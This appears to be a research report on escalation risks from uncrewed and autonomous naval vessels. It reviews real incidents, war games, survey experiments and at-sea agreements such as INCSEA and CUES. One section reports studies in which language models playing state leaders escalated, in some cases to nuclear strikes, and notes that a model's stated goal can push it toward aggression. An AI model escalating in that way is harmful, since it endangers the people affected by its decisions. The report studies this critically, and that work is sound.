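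The decision on how to respond went to President Trump. He said he had been ready to strike three sites but called off the strikes ten minutes beforehand, after a general estimated that 150 people would die. He considered that "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He also said a pilot on board would have made "a big difference". The United States instead imposed new sanctions and, according to news reports, carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

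The lack of a crew gave Trump a reason to hold back, but only after he had come close to launching an attack that could have killed many people. Another president might not have asked for the estimate, or might have given more weight to the cost of the aircraft.

### Iran tows away Saildrones, 2022

On the night of 29 August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guards ship in the Persian Gulf began towing a Saildrone, a small sail-powered vessel with cameras. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians released the Saildrone after about four hours. Two days later, an Iranian frigate in the Red Sea took two more Saildrones on board. Two American destroyers arrived, and the frigate's crew released the craft the next morning.

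Iran said the Saildrones were a danger to shipping. The U.S. Navy could watch the seizures from nearby ships, so it knew where the craft were and who had them. Its crews used radio calls and the presence of their ships to recover all three without either side firing, although some cameras were missing.

Breaking Defense's *USV maker Seasats says drone came within meters of Chinese warship* (2025) notes that the Saildrones belonged to an American experiment with uncrewed vessels in the region. It also reports analysts' view that a carrier strike group can easily guard a valuable drone that stays close, but that staying close removes much of the benefit of having no crew. In the cutter example, the controlling ship would need more than three hours to arrive.

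### Russian jets bring down an MQ-9, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a remotely piloted aircraft, in international airspace over the Black Sea. They repeatedly dumped fuel on it and flew close in front of it. According to the US military, one of the fighters hit the MQ-9's propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea.

The operators saw part of this through the drone's camera. The United States released video of a fighter dumping fuel and of a bent propeller blade, but the picture cut out around the time of the collision. Russia denied any contact. It said the MQ-9 was flying without a transponder signal in an area Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine, and lost control in a sharp turn. The video contradicts some of this account, but it cannot show whether the pilot meant to hit the drone or only to drive it away.

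The Russian pilots' orders are unknown. The pilots apparently had permission to harass the uncrewed aircraft, but they did not fire on it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says that flying in front of a crewed aircraft and dumping fuel on it would have violated INCSEA, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents on and over the high seas. The United States protested and kept flying surveillance missions in the region, but it did not retaliate with force.

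### A Chinese destroyer meets a private drone boat, 2026

In mid-June 2026 a Lightfish, a 12-foot drone boat belonging to the Californian company Seasats, came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the boat had tracked the ship by radar from about 10 nautical miles away.

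The company's staff learned of the encounter immediately and could watch the destroyer through the boat's camera. They saw it change course and apparently observe the boat, but did not know what its captain intended. The captain could see a small craft with nobody on board, but could not reliably check who owned it or whether it carried explosives. The boat was too slow to chase a warship, which may have reassured the destroyer's crew.

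Seasats's chief executive, Mike Flanigan, says its boats should give way to crewed vessels and follow the COLREGs wherever possible. The destroyer's rules of engagement are unknown, but its crew moved away and did not fire. Altman and Rogoway found no case of China firing on one of the company's boats. China's foreign ministry then warned that close approaches to its navy's ships "could lead to accidental incidents", according to Baird Maritime's *Small sea drone gets close to Chinese warship in Philippine waters*. The Philippine embassy also urged all parties to avoid escalation.

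In an earlier encounter, in June 2025, the Chinese destroyer Nanchang shadowed one of the company's Lightfish boats for about 20 minutes northwest of Guam, at one point coming within metres of it, Breaking Defense reported. The boat was broadcasting its position on AIS and reported another vessel, but the company learned what had happened only afterwards. An armed vessel operated the same way would have had no human supervision during the encounter. Chinese warships can also be hard to identify. A Lightfish crossing the Taiwan Strait in May 2026 photographed some that were not broadcasting on AIS, according to Marine Technology News' *Seasats Completes First Autonomous Transit of the Taiwan Strait*.

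The Lowy Institute's *The trigger for Asia's next war privatised* argues that such a company has a reason to seek out these encounters, because footage of a Chinese warship helps it attract investors and customers. A captain who fired on the boat might blame the United States or the Philippines, even though neither government had sent it. This motive is plausible, but the company's boats travel thousands of miles through busy waters, so they would probably meet warships even if the company didn't seek them out.

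### Shots fired in wartime

There appears to be no public case of an armed uncrewed vessel firing first on a crewed ship in a crisis. The known cases of such vessels firing come from wars, in which each side was already attacking the other. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said its Magura drone boats used missiles to shoot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. *World's First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian Sargan-3000 drone boat sank a Russian drone boat in September 2026. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) states that the Ukrainian boat used a machine gun. In each case the Ukrainians mainly had to establish that the target was Russian, rather than judge what it was about to do.

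The United States and Iran have been at war since early 2026, and their disputes over uncrewed craft are more relevant to the cutter example. The table compares their accounts of four incidents near the Strait of Hormuz.

| Date in 2026 | Iranian account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Guards announced that they had captured a Dive-LD underwater drone | An older underwater drone had malfunctioned during a survey |
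| 10 September | The Guards struck a Saildrone on an "aggressive mission" | An official denied that Iran's video showed a Saildrone in flames |
| 14 September | A drone attack hit two fishing boats, and several fishermen were missing | US forces destroyed two small boats whose crews were trying to take a Saildrone |
| 5 December | The Guards announced that they had captured a Corsair drone boat worth over $1.5 million | Unclear |

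Even basic facts are in dispute. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's statement about the malfunction did not address Iran's claim of a capture. Two days later, Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reported the Guards' claim about the Saildrone, and *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reported the American denial. A lost crew would be much harder to hide or invent, because families and colleagues would know who was missing.

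The strike on 14 September is the closest case to the cutter example, because American forces fired on people to keep them from taking an uncrewed vessel. A US military spokesman told the Associated Press that small boats had "attempted to take possession" of the Saildrone (Toropin, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, 2026). A provincial official appears to describe the same strike in Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since fishermen may have tried to salvage a valuable craft. It is unclear what the American forces knew about the crews, or whether they warned them before firing.

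The Saildrone does not appear to have defended itself. The Iranian official described a drone attack, so the weapon that fired may also have been uncrewed, though a person could have been operating it. The rule seems to have allowed lethal force to protect property. Toropin writes that the US military has long described Saildrone technology as commercially available and not sensitive, so protecting secrets was a weak reason to shoot. The strike kept Iran from taking the craft, but in a crisis a strike like this could be the first armed attack. Because the two countries were already exchanging fire, it is hard to tell whether this one made the fighting worse.

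Firing on a craft with nobody on board is much easier to justify. On 29 November US forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that they said was trying to lay mines. They had first identified Iran's Revolutionary Guards as its operator, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM destroys IRGC drone boat attempting to mine Strait of Hormuz*. *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an American aircraft destroyed another on 3 December. If the Americans had misjudged what either boat was doing, Iran would have lost a boat but no crew.

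The Corsair could prove to be the most important capture, because the United States used the same type to strike Bandar Abbas in July. The Guards' first announcement that they had trapped the boat appeared in Press TV's *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone in Strait* (2026), and Iranian state media gave the boat's type and value a day later in Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026). As of 6 December, it is unclear whether the boat was armed or resisted capture.

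### Do states interfere more readily with uncrewed craft?

The evidence suggests that militaries are more willing to fire on uncrewed craft than on crewed ones. The best example is Iran's decision in 2019 to shoot down an American drone rather than a crewed aircraft nearby, and American officers have described a similar preference. In CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, current and former operators and policymakers discussed four hypothetical missions. Most began by saying that an attack on a drone would bring the same retaliation as an attack on a crewed aircraft. But as they went into detail, they largely agreed that a naval commander would be more likely to shoot at an approaching drone than at an approaching aircraft with a pilot.

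This is partly because a commander has fewer other options against a drone. A pilot may turn away when a fighter flies alongside or a ship fires a warning shot, but CSIS points out that a drone's operator may not feel threatened by such a display or even see it. The Russian pilots over the Black Sea could have been trying to drive away an operator who was in no danger.

Crewed craft have also faced interference. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and China detained the 24 Americans for 11 days. In January 2016 Iran captured two US Navy boats and held their ten sailors overnight. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft that can carry about 30 people. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation of a technical malfunction, but the BBC later reported that the pilot had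 mistaken an order for permission to fire.

Incident counts alone don't show whether uncrewed craft are more prone to incidents than crewed craft, because one kind may patrol more than the other. Suppose uncrewed craft had five incidents in 10,000 patrol days and crewed craft had one in 1,000. The uncrewed craft would have more incidents but half the rate. States also tend to send uncrewed craft on missions they consider too dangerous for a crew, so a higher rate could partly reflect the danger of those missions.

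Shugart sees a possible benefit in these losses. If governments can damage each other's machines without killing anyone, they may have a way to apply pressure without going to war. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. The 2019 and 2023 cases fit the idea, as does the muted American response after Iran captured a stealth drone in 2011, though CSIS notes that the secrecy of that mission may have been the real reason for the muted response.

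In February 2018, by contrast, Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then sent jets to attack the Syrian base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, whose two crew members ejected, and Israel responded by attacking 12 Iranian and Syrian targets. According to CSIS, Israel thought that destroying a drone alone would not hurt Iran enough to deter it. This shows a weakness in the half-rung idea. If losing a drone matters little to its owner, the other side may look for a target that matters more, and that target may have people in it.

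The 2018 fighting stopped short of a war between Israel and Iran, but a handful of calm endings is weak evidence that the next incident will end the same way. Even if the five encounters from 2016 to 2026 were independent and typical, the fact that none led to war would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk of war above about 45% per incident. The true risk is probably far lower, but five cases are too few to show how low. They are also not a random sample. Governments may have kept other incidents secret, especially ones in which a craft failed, spied inside another state's territory or fired by mistake.

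None of the uncrewed craft in the five main cases carried a weapon, and software did not choose whether to use force in any of those cases. The cases therefore provide evidence about what happens when a government loses an uncrewed craft, but almost none about what happens when one kills someone. The ambiguous law on seizures may encourage states to test one another, as the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office (2023), a Pentagon office, warned after the Saildrone incidents. This effect could be different if the craft might shoot.

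### What explosive drone boats have changed

Warship crews now have good reason to fear small uncrewed boats. In January 2017 the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, hit a Saudi frigate with a drone boat full of explosives. They have since used such boats repeatedly against shipping in the Red Sea. In the Black Sea, Ukraine used drone boats to sink several Russian ships. Altman and Rogoway write that attacks on the fleet and its bases forced Russia to move many ships from occupied Crimea to ports in mainland Russia.

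The financial risk is very uneven. A Lightfish costs about $240,000, while the destroyer it approached may be worth $1 billion, according to Baird Maritime. The Lightfish's low profile often helps it avoid detection. If a faster boat came into view 2 nautical miles away and approached at 40 knots, the destroyer's crew would have three minutes to identify it, warn it and stop it. A warning has little effect if nobody is on board to respond, and the crew may not be able to tell from the boat's behaviour whether it carries a camera or a bomb.

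If losing the warship does 50 units of harm, as before, and wrongly destroying a harmless, empty boat does 1, then by the threshold formula the captain has reason to fire when the chance of attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. In the cutter example, the chance had to be above about 98% before the uncrewed vessel had reason to fire, because firing would have endangered people to protect a machine.

The calculation changes sharply if someone might be on board. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a crew, and wrongly firing on that crew does 50 units of harm, the average harm of a mistake rises to 5.9 and the threshold to about 11%. If the captain knows there is a crew, the threshold is 50%. Checking for people is therefore one of the most useful things a warship's sailors can do before firing, though an attacker could exploit this by putting dummies on deck.

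Even before drone boats became common, fear of small craft led to at least one deadly mistake. In October 2000 suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS Cole. In July 2012 a security team on the USNS Rappahannock, an American supply ship, fired on a fishing boat off Dubai, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three. The Navy said the boat ignored warnings, but survivors said they heard none.

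Warships also fire when they are not sure they are the target. In December 2023 the destroyer USS Mason shot down an aerial drone heading towards it from Houthi-controlled Yemen. Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*, reports that the Navy called this self-defence, although officials did not know whether the ship was the target. Firing was reasonable in waters where the Houthis were attacking ships, and a mistake would have killed nobody because the drone had no crew.

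How much a captain should fear a small boat depends on the region. Flanigan told Altman and Rogoway that crews in the Black Sea presumably assume every drone boat is armed. Elsewhere, boats from his company, Seasats, meet commercial ships almost every day, and most mariners either don't notice them or are curious. This regional difference may shrink. The company's Lightfish can travel more than 8,000 nautical miles, so attacks are now possible far from any coast. According to Baird Maritime, Seasats is also about to produce a larger boat with a bay that might be able to carry munitions. A captain used to ignoring the company's boats might then ignore an armed one.

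The cutter's captain could have the same fear and suspect that the motionless vessel is a bomb. The captain might shoot at it from 2 miles away instead of coming closer to inspect it. If the vessel then started its engines to leave, the crew could mistake this for the start of an attack. To reduce that danger, its instructions should make it turn away from the cutter before it speeds up, and broadcast by radio that it is leaving.

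## What have war games and experiments found about escalation?

Real incidents cannot show what a government would have done if the craft it lost had carried a crew. War games can come closer, because researchers can run several groups of players through the same invented crisis, changing one detail between groups. In games and surveys, officers retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew, but states also seem to take more risks when using drones and when confronting them. Very little of this research covers armed craft that fire autonomously.

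### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The clearest comparison comes from seven games that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran in autumn 2017 and described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). The 28 participants, all with military experience, worked in teams of three to five and had 30 minutes to plan an American response to a shootdown. In the scenario, the United States is helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile destroys an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The scenario was identical for every team except for the aircraft and its occupants. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

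None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance of random assignment putting exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. Because seven games are so few, Lin-Greenberg relies more on what the players said to one another than on statistics.

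The drone teams joked about the loss, and one player summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that a weak response would invite further attacks. One team moved its flights away from the border, while another planned to send fighter escorts and threatened strikes if Katunia fired again. A second loss might therefore have brought a much stronger response than the first, and the escorts would have put pilots in danger.

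The crewed-aircraft teams were angrier and more willing to take risks, and two of them would have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. But they too tried to limit the fighting. One team overruled a member who wanted to position forces before using them, but then chose to hit a single missile site instead of the whole air-defence network. Another picked aircraft hangars as targets to avoid killing people.

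Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar shootdown. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site, and on average chose milder ones when the aircraft was a drone. This was true even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued, so officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even when no one dies.

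These results have limits. Nobody played Katunia, so the games show a first response but not how the crisis would have continued. The players were also planning for a senior commander, and a president who faces voters might choose differently. Price may also matter. A Predator cost a little over $4 million and an MC-12 about $17 million, and one player called the Predator mostly disposable. A government might care more about losing an armed vessel that cost $40 million.

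The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found also applies to only one side of the cutter example. If the cutter's crew seized the uncrewed vessel, its owner would be in a position like that of the teams that had lost a drone. If the vessel fired and killed some of the 60 people on the cutter, the cutter's government would be in the position of the teams that had lost a crew, all of which recommended strikes. The finding therefore gives no reason to expect a mild response to an uncrewed vessel that kills people.

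### Games with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on a war game in which every side had autonomous weapons. The game was set in a future where China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used these settings to signal resolve. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

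The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the fighting instead escalated until people died, which "really raised the temperature". As in Lin-Greenberg's results, the players' behaviour changed when people were killed. Wong said the machines also escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage.

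The game produced mixed evidence on what uncrewed forces signal. It suggested that crewed systems may deter better, as Dunley argued about warships. But it also suggested that allies and rivals may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. Using autonomy settings as signals would be harder at sea than in a game, because captains cannot see those settings.

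RAND described the work as exploratory. Its main weakness is that there was no parallel game in which players had only crewed forces, so it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from autonomy. Players who know the game is about AI and escalation may also look for ways to make the machines affect the outcome.

Another RAND project did compare levels of autonomy. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. The researchers wanted to know how well the vehicles performed in a land battle between two companies of troops. Because the players were already fighting, the game did not cover the decision that matters most in a crisis, whether to start shooting.

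### The South China Sea exercise

Thomas Shugart's 2024 CNAS report on uncrewed systems also drew on a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through their decisions instead of moving forces in detail. Shugart and Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution set the exercise in the South China Sea around 2030, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. In the scenario, an American carrier strike group supports the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and the United States and China both deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and small submarines.

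The exercise tested rules of conduct for uncrewed craft, in forms ranging from an American declaration to a detailed agreement with China. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejected or violated them. But CNAS (2024) reported that scenario exercises suggested the rules might not work in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could themselves be stabilising. A government that wanted to use Shugart's "half-rung" of attacking only machines might disregard rules against such attacks.

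This exercise was closer to the cutter example than Lin-Greenberg's games were, because it was set at sea and both sides had uncrewed vessels. But Shugart wrote the proposed rules and then helped design the exercise to assess them, which could have favoured his proposals. A better test would compare groups with and without the rules.

### Evidence from reviews of real operations

*Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, which is often cited in this debate, summarises a review of uncrewed operations, not an experiment. CNA, a research organisation that works with the US Navy, reviewed competition at sea between states that are not at war, using systems expected between 2017 and 2025. It concluded that uncrewed systems can make deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely. It also found that forces may think less about the consequences of attacking a machine, but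 may wait longer before defending one of their own. An uncrewed craft may provoke an attack more readily, but its owner may feel less pressure to respond because there is nobody to rescue.

Some of CNA's points concern rules of engagement. An operator outside the region may know less about the local orders, and commanders may supervise an operator less closely when no crew is at risk. A crewed ship may also have defensive instructions that nobody has updated or practised for encounters with foreign uncrewed craft. The cutter's crew could therefore be as unsure about their own rules as about the vessel's. CNA urged the US military to clarify how its rules apply to uncrewed systems. Its list helps identify risks, but it does not show how often each occurs or which effect is stronger.

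The second study, published by The Forge, an Australian military education website, argues that automated and autonomous weapons make unintended escalation more likely because leaders take more risks when none of their own people are in danger, opponents may mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack, and faster decisions leave less time for restraint. Its evidence consists of cases, including Iran's shootdown of an American drone in 2019, the loss of an MQ-9 over the Black Sea in 2023, and the fighting that followed Israel's destruction of an Iranian drone in 2018.

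These cases illustrate how escalation could happen, but they cannot show that uncrewed systems make it more likely. The paper did not compare them with similar incidents involving crewed craft, or with the many drone losses that did not lead to escalation. Most of the drones were remotely operated, so they provide little evidence about autonomy. The paper illustrates faster decisions with Israeli targeting software that reportedly left people about 20 seconds to review each target in Gaza, but that software was used in a war rather than a crisis.

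The paper makes a better argument about errors. It answers critics who say automation reduces mistakes by arguing that the number of mistakes matters less than how serious they are and whether anyone notices them. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so occupied with a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice their autopilot had begun a slow descent, and 101 people died. An operator watching several vessels might similarly miss the one whose software had misclassified a cutter. To settle the question, though, researchers would also have to count the serious errors that go unnoticed on crewed ships.

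Lin-Greenberg and The Forge draw opposite conclusions from Iran's 2019 shootdown of an American drone. Lin-Greenberg cites it as restraint because the United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. The Forge cites it as escalation because Iran attacked an American aircraft and the dispute then spread to computer networks. Both readings are reasonable, since Lin-Greenberg compares the response with what might have followed the death of a crew, while The Forge compares it with no attack at all.

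### When a machine makes the mistake

If an uncrewed vessel fires on the cutter by mistake, the cutter's government could be less angry than if a captain had done the same, because a malfunction implies no hostile decision. It could also be angrier, because the owner chose to deploy a weapon that no person could stop. Survey experiments can test these reactions by giving different groups the same story and changing only whether a captain or an uncrewed vessel fired.

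In a 2019 study by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, people read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent deciding whether to strike a terrorist compound, which would put a child's life at risk. Among those willing to judge a machine morally, more than 80% thought it should launch the missile, and people held the human pilot to the same standard. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently for their decisions, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the choice.

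The survey gives some reason to expect a machine's shot to provoke a different reaction, but the strike in the survey was deliberate, not an error. The respondents were also outside observers assigning blame, whereas the cutter's government would have dead sailors and would have to decide whether to retaliate.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a war game in which American national security experts played through a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. The first version of the study reported on 107 players, and a later one on 214. The players first advised on the rules for a new AI weapon, including whether to let it fire automatically and whether American forces should hold fire unless fired upon. They then learned that the president had chosen fully automatic fire and that the weapon had fired by mistake, causing Chinese casualties, and they recommended what the United States should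 do next.

This game was more relevant than the others to writing rules for an armed machine. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained with it. But they did not compare the misfire with an equivalent mistake by a person, and the players represented the country whose weapon had misfired. A test for the cutter example would put players in the victim's government and tell half of them that a person had fired and the other half that a machine had.

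### Does automation make a threat more credible?

Schelling's argument that a state can gain from giving up its freedom to choose has some experimental support. In 2025 the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated its launch system than when people kept control.

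It is uncertain how far this applies to an armed vessel. A nuclear attack is so terrible that even a small increase in its likelihood may change a decision, while the loss of a cutter is a much smaller threat. Respondents also had time to read about the system but could not test it, whereas a cutter's captain can move closer and see how the vessel responds. Most importantly, respondents knew that the threat was automated, while the captain might not know that the vessel is.

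The result is compatible with RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better. Sending a crew shows that a state cares enough to risk lives, while automating a response shows that it may be unable to back down. A navy could in principle do both by putting an automatic weapon on a crewed ship.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have recently run many crisis games with language models instead of people playing the leaders of states. In several, the models tended to escalate. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, for example, all three models attacked civilian objects. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London played models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them.

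In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the states tested nuclear weapons as a demonstration but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without any tests. In the third, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

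League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by a game cause much of the escalation. Others blame the models' training text, which contains far more about threats and deterrence than about compromise. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their players could propose any move, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this difference may also have affected the results.

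Running such a game a thousand times measures one model's behaviour precisely but does not remove the model's biases, which may affect every run. League and Dawson also found that models sometimes follow the historical record instead of responding to events in the game. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before.

Language models also make poor substitutes for human players. *Human vs. Machine* compared its experts with language models in the same crisis game. The two groups made fairly similar choices overall but differed on particular actions, and the models' behaviour depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the game. When a model simulated a discussion between advisers, the advisers hardly disagreed. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome.

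These simulations are weak evidence about a vessel that applies fixed rules. A model playing a president interprets a whole crisis and can choose among many actions, from a protest to a nuclear strike. The vessel's program only checks set conditions, such as whether the cutter has come within a certain distance or has fired, so it has no tendency to escalate beyond what its authors wrote. A game between two simulated presidents doesn't test the vessel's dangers, which come from bad sensor data, poorly chosen thresholds and the other side's ignorance of both.

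Engineers could study those dangers more directly by running the vessel's actual program against thousands of simulated ships, including some that follow the rules other navies are likely to use. Such a test could have revealed the missile exchange between vessels A and B. It would need a language model only to play the captains of crewed ships, if at all, and researchers would have to check that those captains behaved like real ones.

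League and Dawson's result is more relevant to a vessel on which a language model reads the orders. If changing a model's goal can turn it from cautious to aggressive, a phrase such as "do not allow the vessel to be captured" might make it more likely to fire even under the same rules on force. Testers should therefore vary the mission as well as the rules. The simulations could also be relevant ashore if officials ask a model for advice after an incident.

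### Milder retaliation, more incidents

The findings on retaliation and risk-taking concern different stages of a crisis, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lin-Greenberg's main games began after Katunia had shot down the aircraft. They measured how strongly the aircraft's owner responded, but not whether the lack of a crew had made the flight or the shootdown more likely. The Forge's argument is mostly about those earlier decisions.

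Lin-Greenberg accepts that both effects can exist. He cites surveys in which American officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. In another war game he ran, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. His *Game of Drones* (2019) had already argued that drones are attractive for testing disputed borders, and that shooting them down is an attractive way to object. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that his later book says drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder", an idea close to Shugart's half-rung.

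Whether uncrewed craft make armed retaliation more or less common depends on the size of each effect. If a navy sends out *N* patrols a year, a rival attacks a share *a* of them, and each attack has a chance *r* of leading to armed retaliation, the expected number of retaliations a year is *N* × *a* × *r*. The table gives an invented example.

| Invented case | Patrols a year | Share attacked | Attacks | Chance of retaliation per attack | Expected retaliations |
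|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships | 100 | 1% | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Uncrewed vessels, same number of patrols | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Uncrewed vessels, four times as many patrols | 400 | 5% | 20 | 5% | 1 |

In this example, replacing crewed ships with uncrewed vessels halves the expected number of retaliations, even though attacks are five times as common. But if the navy also sends out four times as many patrols because they are cheap and safe, the expected number is twice what it was with crewed ships. Lin-Greenberg's games give good reason to think that the chance of retaliation after an attack (*r*) falls. No comparable measurements exist for how much the number of patrols (*N*) and the chance of an attack on each patrol (*a*) rise, so the experiments cannot show whether total retaliations would rise or fall.

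The chance of retaliation may also grow with each loss. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones to spare. One of his drone teams threatened to respond to the next attack with strikes. If *r* rose from 5% to 10% after several losses, the advantage in the second row of the table would disappear.

The formula leaves out the risk that an armed vessel could kill someone in any of these encounters. If the vessels in the third row wrongly fired on a crewed ship in one patrol out of 1,000, 400 patrols a year would add an average of 0.4 deadly incidents. The evidence about restraint after losing a machine would not apply to those incidents.

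### What researchers have varied

Most of this research compares crewed and uncrewed craft rather than remote operation and autonomy. For example, the drone in Lin-Greenberg's games was remotely piloted. The table shows how far each experiment or game went towards testing autonomy or unknown rules.

| Study | Did researchers vary autonomy? | Did they vary what players knew about the other side? |
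|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | No, only whether the aircraft had a crew | No |
| RAND, 2020 deterrence game | No, the players chose their own settings | No |
| Tarraf and colleagues | Yes, but in a battle that had already begun | No |
| *Human vs. Machine* | No, only the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training | No |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Yes, for a nuclear threat | No, respondents were told when the threat was automated |
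| CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* | Not for individual weapons | Yes, but only about the rival's use of AI |

The CSIS study came closest to testing unknown rules. In early 2023, players with at least ten years' experience in national security took part in simulated crises between nuclear powers. CSIS randomly varied how much they knew about the rival's level of AI integration in national security. That level had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

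That is mildly reassuring about one kind of uncertainty, but it does not show that secret rules of engagement are harmless. A captain who knows that a rival uses a lot of AI still does not know whether a vessel will fire at half a nautical mile. The CSIS players were also managing a whole crisis, in which the behaviour of one weapon might hardly matter. That behaviour could be the most important fact for the captain of a cutter.

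None of these studies varied whether players knew the other side's rules of engagement. A fairly simple experiment could do so by having naval and coast guard officers play the cutter's captain. Only half would know when the uncrewed vessel warns and when it fires. Researchers would record how close each officer went to the vessel and whether it fired.

Such a study would need more players than most war games have had. Suppose 60% of captains who do not know the rules would approach within half a nautical mile, compared with 30% of those who know them. Researchers would need about 42 officers in each group, or 84 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing remote operation against autonomy in the same study would require four groups of that size, or 168 officers. The officers should come from several countries, since a captain's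 willingness to approach may depend on orders and habits that differ between coast guards.

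## Could states make the rules known, or limit them by agreement?

A navy can announce some of its rules for uncrewed vessels and keep the rest secret, and rival navies can agree on how their ships should behave near one another. Such agreements have helped warships avoid collisions, but they are mostly written for ships with crews. Rivals also cannot check in advance what a vessel's software will do, so the most promising measures cover behavior that another captain can see or hear, such as a warning at a known distance.

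### Existing rules for encounters at sea

Four sets of rules matter most. One is the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary set of signals and rules of conduct for naval ships that 21 navies adopted at a meeting in China. Shugart identified the gaps listed here for CUES and the US-China memorandum.

| Rules | Who follows them | Main requirements | Where they presume a crew |
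|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs (1972) | All vessels at sea | Keep a lookout, give way by fixed rules, show set lights and shapes | The lookout must use sight and hearing |
| INCSEA (1972) | US and Soviet (now Russian) naval ships and military aircraft | Stay well clear, stage no mock attacks, shine no searchlights at a ship's bridge, announce dangerous exercises | Warships have crews by definition, and only "manned" aircraft count |
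| US-China memorandum (2014), with a 2015 supplement on aircraft | The two countries' military vessels and aircraft | Avoid unsafe actions, such as pointing lasers at people, and do not board the other side's vessels without consent | The definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships |
| CUES (2014) | Navies that have adopted it | Avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radar at others, use standard radio phrases | Uncrewed vessels do not count as warships, and the code gives no way to talk to them |

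The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) has the longest record. According to CNAS, it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between American and Soviet ships, although Soviet warships still pushed against American ones in the 1980s. Relations between the two governments were improving when they signed it, which may explain part of the reduction. The two navies also met every year to review incidents in private, so officers could complain without starting a diplomatic dispute.

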